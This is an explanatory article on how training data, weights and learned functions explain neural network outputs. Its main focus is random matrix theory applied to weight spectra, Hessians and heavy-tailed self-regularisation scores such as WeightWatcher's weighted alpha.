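# Explaining neural network outputs from data, weights and learned functions together

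## What are the data, the weights and the learned function, and what needs explaining?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the words of an unfinished sentence, and returns an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them step by step until the outputs agree with a collection of examples, the training data. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and a person can read every one of them and still not know why the network gives one output and not another.

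The training data shape the weights, and the weights determine the function from inputs to outputs. An explanation of an output can start from any of the three.

### Layers, weights and training

Write f(x; θ) for the network, where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. A simple case has two layers:

f(x; θ) = A σ(W x)

Here x is a list of numbers and W is a matrix, a table of weights. Each row of W holds the weights of one hidden neuron, and multiplying W by x gives each neuron's weighted sum of the inputs. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum, which makes no important difference here.) The function σ then acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the hidden layer's activations, which a second matrix, A, combines into the output. Deeper networks repeat the pattern,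 using one layer's activations as the next layer's input. Without σ, a deep network could compute only what a single matrix can, because A(Wx) equals (AW)x.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ). For numerical targets the loss is often the squared difference between output and correct answer, averaged over the training examples. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

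θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, drawn in random order, so the final weights depend on the order of the data as well as on the random starting weights. Researchers control both with a number called the random seed.

Every part of this process can be inspected. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that one can record each weight, activation and gradient at any moment, an advantage few sciences have. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because very many quantities interact nonlinearly and the data themselves are hard to describe simply.

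### Memorising, generalising and grokking

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a network will give good outputs on new inputs, which is what users want. Researchers therefore set some data aside as a test set and measure accuracy there. A network generalises if it does well on the test set, and has only memorised if it reproduces the training answers but fails on new inputs.

The same architecture can generalise or merely fit its training data, depending on the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, then trained them again from scratch with every label replaced by a random one. One of them, a small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times.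 On test pictures it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about what guessing would give. The number of weights, the architecture and the optimiser were the same in both runs. An explanation of generalisation that mentions only these must therefore fail, because it would apply equally to both trained networks.

A network can also start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all possible equations for operations such as division modulo 97 and held back the rest. Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little sign of generalising before about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on the held-back equations approached 100% only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump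 grokking.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, report that grokking appears mostly with small algorithmic datasets, that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed, and that it is no practical concern in training frontier models. They still consider it useful for stress-testing general theories. It suits that purpose because the training score barely moves for hundreds of thousands of steps while the function changes completely on unseen inputs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy need not happen together. In the simple model it analyses, the useful component can be close to its ideal value while leftover fitting of irrelevant detail still holds test accuracy down. A network can therefore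 test poorly even when its weights already contain most of a good solution.

### Singular values and covariance

Statistical theories of the weights work mainly with singular values. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a mixture of these two, and W stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. The numbers 3 and 1 are the singular values of W, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are its special input directions. Any matrix has such a set of perpendicular input directions, although the outputs usually point in different directions from the inputs.

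The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. In the example, WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the singular values are again 3 and 1. The set of all singular values of a weight matrix is its weight spectrum.

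Data also have preferred directions, along which they vary most. Suppose an input is two neighbouring pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so let their correlation be 0.9. The covariance matrix, with variances on its diagonal and covariances off it, then has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.9 along (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, and 0.1 along (1, −1), where one brightens as the other darkens, so nearly all the variation lies along the first direction. Deeper in a network, a layer's inputs are the activations of the layer below, and their covariance matrix is the activation covariance.

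When these pixels pass through W, the output variance along each special direction is the input variance times the square of the singular value. That gives 9 × 1.9 = 17.1 along (1, 1) and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 along (1, −1). If the pixels instead had correlation −0.9, the variances would be 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 1 × 1.9 = 1.9. The direction with the smaller singular value would then have the larger output variance, even though W and its spectrum are unchanged.

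### The lazy regime and feature learning

How much the weights record of the data also depends on how far training moves them. Suppose a network's output carries a large multiplier α. A tiny movement of the weights, of order 1/α, then suffices to change the output by as much as the training data demand. Over so short a distance the network behaves almost like a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

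f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. These sensitivities are set by the random initialization and stay fixed, so training changes only how much each one is used. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this lazy training. It proved that, for a network whose output starts at zero, the gap between the weights' true path and their path under the linear approximation shrinks as 1/α² over any fixed training time, where α is the factor that scales the output. With the right scaling, almost any model with adjustable parameters can train this way.

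The alternative is feature learning, in which the weights move enough to change the hidden activations. Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate another network with only three. When the output multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When the multiplier is 30, the weights hardly move, even though the loss falls.

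Lazy training is easier to analyse, but Chizat and colleagues found that the convolutional networks common in computer vision perform worse under it, and they thought it unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed on hard tasks. However, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, is close to lazy. Lazy training can make it harder to find traces of learning in the weights, because a lazily trained network can fit its data with matrices that are still almost the random ones it began with.

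### Generalisation and single outputs

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". We can ask why networks of this kind label most new photographs correctly, or why this network labelled this photograph "dog" rather than "wolf". The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) separate these questions in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They address the first question, generalisation, which they trace to the statistical structure of natural images. The second belongs to explainable AI, which looks for the input features that a person could recognise as responsible for a particular decision.

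Explaining why a network generalises need not explain why it made a particular decision. Batterman and Woodward argue that the regularities that make generalisation possible may be too intricate to translate into human categories, in which case knowing them would do little to make a single decision intelligible. Networks with the same test score can also behave differently, and whatever explains the shared score cannot explain those differences. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training pipelines, in areas from medical imaging to language processing, that produce many networks with equally good test scores but very different behaviour after deployment. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar instability on individual test items among language models fine-tuned with different seeds.

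In the other direction, suppose a network has memorised random labels. One might trace its answer on a training picture, weight by weight, back to the arbitrary label in the data. That would fully explain the output but nothing about generalisation, because the network does not generalise. A defender of explainable AI could reply that explanations of every correct test answer, added together, would explain the test score. They would explain that network's score, but not why training so regularly finds networks that score well, which is what Batterman and Woodward want to know.

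Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish ignorance of the patterns that a trained function encodes from ignorance of how the weights evolved during training. They expect progress on the second to help with the first, since training produces the function. They are less hopeful than Simon and colleagues about how far this can go, because learning in neural networks is inherently sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and some of the resulting opacity may be irreducible.

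### Why no single description is enough

A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights. The two-pixel example already shows this, and ReLU makes the dependence stronger because the input determines which neurons are active and therefore which weights contribute.

Different weights can also compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the ways this can happen. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. So does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Swapping rows does not affect the singular values, but rescaling a row can. For example, multiplying the first row of the example matrix by 10 and dividing the first column of A by 10 leaves the output the same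 for every input. The matrix's rows become (20, 10) and (1, 2), and its singular values change from 3 and 1 to about 22.4 and 1.3.

Hidden activations have the same problem. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that solve XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. For each network, they tabulated how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs. By adding neurons with no effect on the output, duplicating neurons and rescaling them, they obtained networks that computed identical functions but had nearly uncorrelated tables. They also found that networks computing different functions could have closely matching tables.

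These constructions show that such weight settings are possible, but training may not move freely among them. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest overall size removes the ambiguity. Spectra of networks trained in similar ways might therefore be comparable in practice, but this would depend on the training procedure and could not be established from the weights alone.

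The training data also don't fully determine the learned function, and how much they leave open depends on the task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10. With the true labels, the networks largely agreed on both training and test pictures. With one fixed set of random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures but disagreed on new ones, and they grew more confident in their conflicting answers. So knowing a function's values on the training inputs may tell us almost nothing about its values on other inputs.

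Language models fall between these extremes. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of openly released models, varying the random seed, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from five of these seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The models became more similar while they were learning plain word frequencies, then diverged sharply as they began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed best on common words and poorly on rare ones. These models are tiny by current standards, and since agreement improved with size, much larger ones may differ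 less.

The learned function specifies the output for every input but does not explain why the network produces it. Even a complete table of inputs and outputs would not show which training examples led to an output or which weights computed it.

Random matrix theory, the mathematics of large matrices with random entries, can be used to describe the weights by their statistics. Its Marchenko–Pastur law gives the spectrum of a matrix with independent random entries, which serves as a baseline for detecting the effects of training. The method needs only the weight matrices, a large practical advantage when the training data are private or too big to handle. Is this description enough to explain what a trained network does? If not, what does one gain by studying the data, the weights and the learned function together?

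## What does random matrix theory predict for a weight matrix?

Training starts from random weights drawn from a chosen distribution, so we know the statistics of an untrained weight matrix in advance. These statistics give a null model, which describes the matrix as if it contained no information about the data. If a trained matrix departs from the null model, training caused the departure, and the departing part is a natural place to look for what the network learned. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the spectra of large networks as heavy-tailed and treats violations of the random laws as very strong evidence of non-random structure. Agreement with the null model is much weaker evidence that no learning occurred.

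### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix with M rows and N columns, M no larger than N, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation τ. As the matrix grows while its shape M/N stays the same, its singular values settle into a fixed distribution, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967. They lie between two edges:

s± = τ√N (1 ± √(M/N))

Between the edges, the density of singular values is

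ρ(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (π M τ² s)

These formulas depend only on the shape of the matrix and the variance τ². In the limit, the law is the same whether the entries follow a normal or a uniform distribution, so it covers the common ways of initialising a network.

For example, if a layer has 250 neurons and 1,000 inputs, and its random weights have variance 1/1000, then τ√N = 1 and √(M/N) = 0.5, so its 250 singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5. This untrained matrix stretches some inputs three times as much as others, so unequal singular values are not by themselves a sign of learning. For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero and the spread is even wider.

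### When a learned direction becomes visible

Suppose training adds one pattern to this random matrix X, so that the layer answers an input direction v with an output direction u:

W = X + θuvᵀ

Here u and v have length 1, and θ is the strength of the pattern. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the largest singular value when the matrix is large. With c = M/N and entries of variance 1/N, it tends to

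s₁ = √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ  if θ is above c^(1/4)

and otherwise to the ordinary edge, 1 + √c. In the example c = 0.25, so the threshold is about 0.71. Their formulas also give the squared overlap between the top singular vectors of W and the true directions u and v, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u | Squared overlap with v |
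|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 (the edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

A direction of strength 1 produces an outlier singular value near 1.58, but a direction of strength 0.6 produces no outlier, and the top singular vectors have no detectable overlap with it.

The threshold is the strength above which W stretches some mixture of the learned direction v and random directions more than it stretches any purely random direction. The random part alone stretches a typical input direction by about 0.5, but there are so many directions that it stretches some by 1.5. A pattern of strength 0.6 raises the stretch of v to √(0.25 + 0.36), or about 0.78, and W stretches no mixture by more than 1.5. At strength 1, W stretches v by only about 1.12, but it stretches certain mixtures by up to 1.58, which produces the outlier. The top singular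 vector is such a mixture, so it matches the learned direction only partly.

This effect is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the three researchers who described it in 2005 for covariance matrices estimated from samples. In those matrices, an eigenvalue detaches from the bulk only once the signal behind it passes a threshold (Ettori, 2026, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*).

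Singular values can reveal patterns that are too spread out to see in individual weights. A pattern of strength 1 spread evenly over the 250,000 entries changes each by 0.002, while the random entries have a typical size of 0.03. A pattern below the threshold can still affect the function. With a pattern of strength 0.6, the layer responds to v about 56% more strongly than an untrained layer would. If the data vary a great deal along v, the outputs may change considerably even though the singular values contain no outlier.

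The theorem also assumes that the added pattern is independent of the random part, but in real networks gradient descent computes every update from the current weights. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) splits weights into a random part and a low-rank signal, but describes this as a modelling device, not a claim about how trained networks are built.

The edge depends on τ, which is unknown after training and has to be estimated from the bulk, even though the bulk is what one is trying to identify. In a finite matrix, the largest random singular value also fluctuates around the edge. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) corrects for this using the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes such fluctuations. With the paper's settings, the upper edge in the example moves from 1.5 to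 about 1.503. A pattern of strength 0.8, whose predicted singular value is 1.51, is only just above the corrected edge.

### Spacings and singular vectors

Random matrix theory also makes predictions that do not depend on the variance. One concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Since these values are more crowded in some parts of the spectrum than in others, one first rescales them so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. For a large random matrix, the gaps d then closely follow a formula that the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed for the energy levels of atomic nuclei, the Wigner surmise:

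P(d) = (πd/2) exp(−πd²/4)

Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix repel one another, so very small gaps between them are rare. Under the Wigner surmise, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with about 10% for points scattered independently along a line.

A related test covers longer stretches of the spectrum by counting the singular values in an interval that should contain ten on average. For independent points, the variance of this count is 10 and grows in proportion to the interval's length. For a random matrix, it is about 0.9 and grows only with the logarithm of the length.

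These predictions hold for a very wide class of matrices, so they need little fitting, but for the same reason they reveal little about what a particular layer has learned. Rotating the input directions of W changes which inputs the layer responds to but leaves every singular value unchanged, so the singular values alone cannot show which inputs those are.

If a matrix has no preferred directions, each of its singular vectors points in a random direction. The m entries of such a vector then follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. This is the Porter–Thomas law, which also comes from nuclear physics. A vector that relies on a few inputs and ignores the rest does not follow this law. However, the test compares only the histogram of the entries with the bell curve and ignores which entry belongs to which input, so a learned vector whose entries happen to be bell-shaped would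 pass.

### Image classifiers

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied all these tests to trained image networks. On CIFAR-10, they trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers, which reached about 55% test accuracy, and a small convolutional network, which reached 78.5%. They also used three larger networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, already trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

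In the fully connected network they studied most closely, the bulk of the singular values still fitted a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, with some larger values outside it. The gaps between neighbouring singular values agreed with the Wigner surmise in all 22 layers they tested across the different networks. They checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least as big. That probability, the p-value, ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, above the usual 0.05 cut-off for rejection.

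In a layer with 512 singular values, the test rejects the Wigner surmise at the 5% level only if the observed and predicted cumulative curves differ by about 0.06 somewhere. Learned structure confined to 20 of those values could hardly move the observed curve that far, so the test would probably miss it.

The singular vectors were more informative. Most passed the Porter–Thomas test, and those that clearly failed corresponded to the largest singular values. In the small convolutional network, vectors at the lower end of the spectrum also failed, but Thamm and colleagues considered that result less reliable because the matrix had only 300 singular values. They concluded that most of each weight matrix stays random and that the learned information is in relatively few large singular values and their vectors. They said "most" or "the majority" without giving one percentage.

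They then varied how far training moved the weights, using an output multiplier α like the one in the work on lazy training. At α = 5, where training is lazy, the second layer's spectrum stayed close to Marchenko–Pastur and all its singular vectors looked random. At α = 1, large outliers appeared and their singular vectors failed the randomness test. At α = 0.5, where feature learning is strongest, there were more outliers, and some singular vectors for the smallest singular values also failed. Test accuracy was 50.4% at α = 5, 55.2% at α = 1 and 52.7% at α = 0.5, so the network whose weights departed most from randomness was not the most accurate. The gaps between singular values followed the Wigner surmise in all three networks, so they did not distinguish one network from another.

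The lazy network shows that random-looking weights can carry information. When Thamm and colleagues replaced its trained second layer with that layer's random initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. Training had changed the layer enough to affect accuracy, but too little for the tests to detect. They found the change by subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones. The difference had a random bulk and some large singular values whose vectors failed the Porter–Thomas test. Subtraction makes small changes easier to detect because it removes the initial noise exactly, but it requires the starting weights, which developers often do not publish.

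Thamm and colleagues also described a case in which the approach must fail. Suppose a student network learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are random. A perfect student ends up with the teacher's weights, which pass every test of randomness even though they contain everything there was to learn. Whether the approach works therefore depends on the task. Thamm and colleagues argued that it works for image classification because a low-rank matrix can express the rule, and left open whether it would work for other tasks.

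### Later measurements

The share of the spectrum outside the bulk depends on the data as well as the architecture. Nishikawa and colleagues trained similar fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. In a layer with 512 singular values, 20 lay above the Marchenko–Pastur edge after training on MNIST and 95 after CIFAR-10. In the layer before it, which had 1,024, the counts were 51 for MNIST and 226 for CIFAR-10. But the first dense layer of an AlexNet had 10 outliers out of 1,024 on either dataset. The counts are approximate, since another way of estimating the noise gave 112 instead of 95 for the CIFAR-10 layer. They also depend on training settings. On MNIST, batches of 64 examples left more outliers than batches of 256.

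Language models are less uniform. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, a Pythia model and Llama-8B. All three are transformers, in which each word position repeatedly gathers information from others through a step called attention. The query matrices, which help decide where each position gathers information from, had large outliers in all three models. The attention-output matrices, which process the gathered information, stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

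Some matrices also had singular values below the lower edge, which a search for large outliers would miss. This can happen only in matrices that are not square, because the lower edge for a square matrix is zero. In the 250 by 1,000 example, a singular value of 0.2 would be as inconsistent with the random law as one of 1.8. A value below the lower edge means that training has weakened the layer's response to some direction.

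To check these departures against data, Staats and colleagues computed the activation covariance of each layer's inputs on ordinary text and compared its main directions with the layer's singular vectors. In one BERT matrix, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with some covariance direction, compared with roughly 0.1 expected by chance. The overlap was considerably lower inside the bulk. This is better evidence of learning than the outliers alone because it ties particular parts of the weights to the data, but it requires activations as well as weights. A low overlap also does not prove that a direction is useless; testing that requires experiments that remove singular values.

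In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) followed a tiny transformer of about 210,000 weights through training. Its attention key matrices started with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. By the end, 15–25% of the spectrum lay in a tail outside the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve, yet the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues still followed the Wigner surmise. The fitted curve's variance parameter also rose from 1/3 to nearer 1, by different amounts in different layers. The bulk of a spectrum can therefore still fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training has changed it substantially.

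Their theory suggests why the gaps are so resistant. The random choice of batches adds noise to the weights. If xᵢ is the square of a singular value, one training step changes it roughly as follows:

xᵢ → xᵢ + Kᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢ² / (xᵢ − xⱼ) + √2 gᵢ ξᵢ

Kᵢ is the push from the average gradient, ξᵢ is random noise, gᵢ is the strength of that noise, and the sum runs over all the other squared singular values. When two squared singular values are close, their term in the sum is large and pushes them apart. Batch noise can therefore produce Wigner-like repulsion during training, regardless of the gradient. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the strength of this repulsion depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Aarts and colleagues confirmed the theory in a simpler network where they could calculate Kᵢ, but their transformer used a different optimiser and its results are purely empirical.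 If the theory also applies to transformers, agreement with the Wigner surmise is weak evidence that a matrix has kept its initial randomness.

The same caution appears in recent work on larger models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11 pretrained transformers and uses the Marchenko–Pastur edge as a proxy for the boundary between signal and noise. It stresses that trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and that the part of the spectrum below the edge is not purely noise.

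### The curvature of the loss

Researchers have also applied random matrix theory to the Hessian of the loss, the matrix whose entry for weights j and k is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the current weights. For a network with 15 million weights, the Hessian has 15 million rows and 15 million columns.

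Some theories of why gradient descent avoids poor solutions assume that this matrix behaves like a standard random matrix. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with independent entries follow a semicircle distribution, and those of XXᵀ, where X is random, follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. In 2015 Anna Choromanska and colleagues used the first kind of matrix to argue that the local minima of a large network have nearly the same loss as the best one.

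Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, compared these laws with the Hessian spectra of two networks, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-100. The spectra deviated strongly from the predicted shapes, even after allowing for outliers. Most of the measured eigenvalues were close to zero and the rest formed an asymmetric bulk, whereas the semicircle is symmetric and spreads its eigenvalues fairly evenly.

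Granziol also tested the laws on the two parts of the Hessian. The theories predict that one part, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Under this law, if a model has six times as many weights as examples, five-sixths of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie in a band separated from zero by a gap. Granziol found no gap, only a cluster near zero that thinned out rapidly. The network had over ten million weights, too many for its finite size to explain the mismatch.

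Granziol then tried products of several independent random matrices, and matrices with most entries set to zero. Both gave a sharp peak at zero and fitted the measured spectra much better. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, since only about 8% of the Hessian entries sampled from VGG-16 were negligibly small. Both alternatives are still random matrices, so the result counts against the textbook laws and the conclusions that depend on them, but not against random matrix theory as a whole.

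It also does not invalidate the measurements on weight matrices. A weight matrix starts with independent random entries, so the Marchenko–Pastur law describes it at initialization, and the open question is what training changed. The entries of a Hessian are all computed from the same data and weights, so they are never independent, and using a random law for them is a simplifying assumption from the start. Computing a Hessian also requires the training data and the loss, which are not needed to compute a weight spectrum.

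## Can the weight spectrum show how good a network is, without any data?

Many people use networks that someone else trained, with access to the weights but usually not the training data, and they may have no good test for their task. Training leaves outliers in a weight spectrum, so the spectrum may also indicate how well the training went. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, developed this idea into a theory called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, such as a penalty on large weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that ordinary training has a similar effect even without such a penalty, and that the effect is visible in the spectrum.

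### From a random bulk to a heavy tail

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* treats a trained weight matrix W as random noise plus a learned signal, and sorts spectra into phases by the strength of the signal. The spectrum here is the set of eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | It fits the Marchenko–Pastur law, and any signal is too weak to see |
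| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie just above the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers lie well above an intact bulk |
| Bulk-decay | Many eigenvalues lie above the edge, and the bulk fits the law poorly |
| Heavy-tailed | There is no edge, and large eigenvalues thin out slowly |
| Rank-collapse | Most eigenvalues are near zero and a few very large ones dominate |

The last phase is a failure caused by too much regularisation. A matrix can move through the phases during training, but Martin and Mahoney also use them to compare finished networks. They retrained LeNet5, a 1990s network for reading digits, and found that the eigenvalue bulk ended near λ = 3.5, with outliers reaching about 25. Larger networks such as AlexNet and Inception had heavy-tailed spectra.

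To describe a heavy tail, Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to the density of the large eigenvalues:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The number of eigenvalues above λ then falls as λ^(−(α−1)). Half as many eigenvalues lie above 20 as above 10 if α is 2, but only an eighth as many if α is 4. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, and the theory predicts that it also means a better network.

The Marchenko–Pastur law has a sharp edge, whereas power laws are common in physical systems whose parts are correlated over all distances. Martin and Mahoney therefore read a spectrum without an edge as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales. However, the mathematics they borrow describes matrices whose entries are independent but occasionally enormous. If the chance of an entry of size x falls as 1/x^(1+μ), with μ below 4, then the eigenvalues of very large matrices follow a power law with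 α = 1 + μ/2.

The individual weights of trained networks usually have much thinner tails than this. Martin and Mahoney accept that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed entries, and use the random matrix only as a stand-in for a strongly correlated one. This weakens the theory, because the formula relating μ to α no longer describes the weights themselves, and no replacement derives α from correlations in the data.

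Their best experimental evidence comes from training a small image network repeatedly with different batch sizes. As they reduced the batch from 500 examples to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Smaller batches may have caused both changes separately, so the experiment does not show that heavier tails improve accuracy.

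### How WeightWatcher computes a score

Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher turns the theory into a number in four steps:

1. For each weight matrix, compute the eigenvalues λ.
2. Choose a cut-off λmin and estimate α from the n eigenvalues above it, using α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin).
3. Find the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of those eigenvalues and that of the fitted power law. Try other cut-offs and keep the one with the smallest difference.
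4. Multiply each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, and average over the L layers.

The result is called the weighted alpha:

α̂ = (1/L) Σ α × log λmax

For example, eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a cut-off of 1 give α ≈ 1.96, although a real layer has hundreds of eigenvalues. Multiplying the eigenvalues and the cut-off by 10 leaves α unchanged but increases λmax, so α measures the shape of the tail and λmax measures the size of the weights. A lower α̂ predicts a better network.

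Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the singular values, and therefore the score, without changing the function. If we multiply all the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10, log₁₀ λmax rises by 2 in the first layer and falls by 2 in the second, so the score changes unless the two layers have the same α. The score can therefore be a fair way to compare networks only if they were trained in similar ways.

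### The 2021 ranking of published models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied the method to hundreds of published networks, using test accuracies that others had reported. They compared α̂ with two older measures of the size of the weights, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) and the spectral norm (the largest singular value). For four series of image classifiers, they fitted a straight line between each measure and the test error. The table gives R², the share of the variation in error that the line accounts for.

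| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The weighted alpha, α̂, did best on the two ResNet series, and the spectral norm did best on the other two. Since α̂ already includes the spectral norm, adding the exponent helps mainly on the ResNet-1K series, the only one with more than six networks. The networks within a series differ mostly in depth, and all the measures put the five ResNets and the four DenseNets in the right order. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth would have ordered them correctly too.

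The exponent α was more useful for spotting a badly trained network. OpenAI's first GPT has the same number of layers as GPT2-small, but Martin and colleagues describe its training data as deficient. Its α̂ was 7.01 against 9.62 for GPT2-small, so the score ranked the worse model higher. The spectral norm also ranked GPT higher, because some of GPT's layers had unusually small weights. The exponent by itself correctly identified GPT as the worse model, since many of GPT's layers had a very large α, while every layer of GPT2-small had an α of 6 or less.

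Martin and colleagues therefore recommend α̂ for ranking well-trained networks and the plain average of α for finding poor ones. A user with no data would have to know whether their network was well trained before choosing a measure. The fit is also unreliable when α is above 6, although Martin and colleagues consider a large α informative in itself.

Weights can predict accuracy without any theory of heavy tails. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors that ranked convolutional networks from simple statistics of their weights, with an R² above 0.98. The predictors learned from examples in a collection of 120,000 networks trained on four datasets. WeightWatcher has the advantage of needing no such collection, but the 2020 result means that successfully predicting accuracy from weights is weak evidence for Martin and Mahoney's explanation.

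### Do the tails follow a power law?

Thamm and colleagues ran randomness tests on image networks and found most singular values consistent with chance. They also tested whether the tail of the eigenvalue distribution follows a power law. If it does, the share of eigenvalues above λ falls along a straight line in the tail when plotted on logarithmic axes. The Hill estimator measures the slope of the curve at each point there. For a power law the slope is constant, so a plot of the estimates is flat.

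They examined one layer from each of four networks and concluded that the tail was not a power law in three of them. In VGG19 the slope was about 1 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 2 for the largest, so no single exponent described the tail. The p-value for the VGG19 power-law fit was 0.059, just too high to reject a power law, but a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better. In a further set of eight spectra, they rejected a power law in six.

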